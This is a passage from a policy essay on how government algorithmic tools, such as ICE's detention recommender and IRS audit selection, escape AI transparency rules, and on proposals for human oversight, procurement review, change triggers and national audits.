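ICE's tool would probably fall outside the American and European rules because it adds up points that people assigned. The budget office's memo excludes systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules", and the AI Act has a similar exclusion. Although the memo presumes that AI used for immigration detention is high-impact, the best-documented American tool for that purpose may not count as AI. If ICE had used a trained model, removing an option would probably have been a "significant modification" under the memo and led to a new assessment, but the public might not have seen that assessment. In the EU, a regulator could have learned of the change from the technical file, but the public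 could not have looked it up, because the Act puts migration systems in a non-public part of its register.

Many government tools may fall outside these definitions. *Cataloging Algorithmic Decision Making in the U.S. Government* (Lee, Sinchai and colleagues, 2022) classified 716 government algorithms from a database built for journalists. Only 18, or 2.5%, were machine-learning models according to the available documents. Another 187 were other kinds of software, and for the remaining 511 the documents described a procedure, such as a flowchart or scoring sheet, without mentioning software. The entries are not a random sample, and they date from 2020 and 2021, so the share is surely different now. But a rule limited to AI can miss a tool that removes an option for everyone, just because the tool's workings are easy to understand.

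Canada's directive is the most likely to reveal the removal of a tool's release option, because it covers rule-based tools and requires a new public assessment after a change in functionality. A British record should describe what a tool can recommend, so a careful reader could notice that the option was missing if the department had updated the record. But the Home Office has argued that publishing details of its enforcement tool would help people evade it, and it could make the same argument about a detention tool.

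None of the four regimes requires an agency to compare the effort of accepting a recommendation with the effort of rejecting it. The EU's rules guarantee that an official can override a high-risk system, and Canada's questionnaire covers whether a system allows and records overrides. An agency could satisfy both while asking for a written reason only when staff reject a recommendation. IPIC follows rules written by people, so the European and American rules would probably not cover a tool like it. In Britain, a department could mention this requirement for a written reason when it describes human review, but the description could also be accurate without it.

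The audit objective is easier to find because most of these documents include a statement of purpose. An American impact assessment would have to state what the tool was for, but the IRS might argue that it doesn't need one because its selection software follows human-written rules or because opening an audit doesn't affect anyone's rights enough to require it. The EU generally keeps tools for administrative tax proceedings out of its high-risk category for law enforcement, though a tool for reclaiming benefits can be high-risk, and searching for wrongly paid credits is similar. Canada's questionnaire and Britain's records both cover a tool's aims, but an answer such as "to reduce incorrect payments" would satisfy either without revealing that the tool ranked overclaimed credits ahead of larger unpaid taxes.

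Outsiders instead learned about the three cases from a lawsuit, a campaign group's document requests and economists' access to tax records. Even a perfect register would describe only the software, and none of these rules requires an agency to test whether its officials' priorities have changed.

### Human oversight that reassures without correcting

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, made the best-known argument against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required officials to keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. Green argued that people generally can't do what these policies expect, because they can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then make a flawed tool look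 safe and let vendors and agencies blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad if it means that oversight never works. Allegheny County's call screeners caught some miscalculated risk scores, but these were mistakes in individual cases, and rejecting one score does not change the tool's objective for the next family. Green's argument is therefore strongest for objectives and option sets, which frontline staff usually have no authority to change. It also supports adding oversight of the institution rather than removing officials' power to override the tool.

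### Buying software as making policy

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger locate the problem earlier, when an agency buys the tool. *Procurement as Policy* (2019) argues that a machine-learning system often contains choices about values that would otherwise fall to officials. Agencies usually buy such systems under purchasing rules meant to secure a good price and fair competition between suppliers. Those rules don't require anyone to explain why the system treats one mistake as worse than another. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that when a design choice replaces an agency's discretion, the agency should treat it as policy by giving reasons, consulting experts and the public, and choosing designs that let officials see and question the system's assumptions.

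In the hypothetical benefits office, someone would have to defend the vendor's 20% threshold before the contract took effect, so even if the office kept 20%, it would have made that choice itself.

An agency could reply that a recommendation is not binding. American law generally requires public consultation before an agency makes a binding rule, but not before it issues internal guidance or a general statement of policy. ICE's officers kept the power to release people, so the agency could describe its update as guidance, though this is less convincing given how rarely officers departed from advice to detain. Deciding which changes to a system's thousands of settings deserve consultation would be harder. Deleting an option does and changing a font does not, but moving a threshold from 50% to 49% is less clear.

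Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require an agency to follow a new public procedure when an update to a system already in use amounts to amending the rule the system applies. The agency would also keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would give more weight to decisions made with systems the agency had audited against set standards, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise.

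The trigger fits ICE's update well, because removing an option changes the policy even if the risk scores stay the same. The dossier would give courts the version history that an overseer needs. The proposal for audits is riskier. If the standards covered only accuracy and fairness between groups, a tool with an objective nobody had approved could pass, giving the court more reason to accept its results. For example, an accuracy check would not have exposed the fault in the health-cost algorithm. An audit would therefore have to compare the tool's objective with the law or a written instruction.

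### Cost, delay and elected control

These procedures take time, and some of the delay falls on people waiting for a public service. Caputo gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which took three years to change one number in its standard for fine-particle pollution, processing 700,000 comments and publishing a 200-page explanation. A fraud threshold is also one number, and if changing it took as long, an office that found it was investigating too many honest people would have to keep doing so for three years.

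The Office of Personnel Management makes a similar argument about hiring. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average time to fill a federal job at 87 days and says that agencies have avoided useful AI because they read the high-impact standard too cautiously. In Europe, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendment merely postponed the problem.

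These are good arguments against a long consultation for every update, but weaker ones against publishing a dated note when an agency changes an objective, a threshold or the list of possible recommendations. Such a note might take an afternoon. Caputo expects audits of whole systems to save effort as well, because an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions. That seems plausible for a stable fraud model used on 40,000 claims, but less plausible for a language model whose supplier replaces it every few months.

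Another defence of the present arrangements is that elected leaders are supposed to change what agencies do. A new minister's staff may prefer the old policy, and rewriting a tool can apply the new one in every office on the same day. In the terms used here, this is instructed change. Requiring years of procedure first would let the previous government's priorities outlast it. The US Supreme Court moved in this direction too in June 2026, when its ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave presidents more power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Caputo notes that this makes it easier for the public to know whom to hold responsible.

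But this defence depends on people knowing that the leader changed the policy. ICE denied in court that it had a no-release policy, and voters can't judge a decision that the agency says nobody made. Kentucky's legislature put its recommendation to judges in a published law and still got its way, at least for a time. Elected leaders can be required to sign and publish their instructions and still keep the power to steer decisions through software.

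Some secrecy is reasonable, since tax evaders would benefit from knowing the exact score that triggers an audit. An agency could keep that score confidential and still publish what the tool looks for and which actions it can recommend. If publishing even that much would help people evade enforcement, an auditor with a legal right to see the full rules could check them on the public's behalf.

### What national auditors have found

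National audit offices are well placed to detect a change in a tool's goals because they can usually demand documents that an agency would refuse to give a journalist. Their findings suggest that many agencies struggle with much simpler requirements. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. In 2024 the same office counted 433 AI systems across Dutch central government, and only about 5% of them appeared in the public algorithm register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use.

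Other countries' registers have had similar gaps. In 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 American agencies that had reported using AI. Britain's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 transparency records by that January. Some of these figures date from the early days of a new duty, and reporting may have improved since. But Gaikwad and colleagues also cite a review that used public records and could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without publishing proof, but an outsider couldn't know that.

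In a joint guide to auditing machine learning, audit offices in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK warn that developers often focus on a numerical measure of performance and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. Agencies that rely on consultants or ready-made products may not understand the tool well enough to run it properly. Either problem could let a developer's objective replace the agency's own.

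Most of these audits checked whether an agency managed its software properly, including its data, security and documentation. They did not test whether officials' decisions had come to serve different aims. GAO and TIGTA came closer when they questioned how the IRS measured its success. An audit office could go further by rerunning a fixed set of old files through each new version of a tool.
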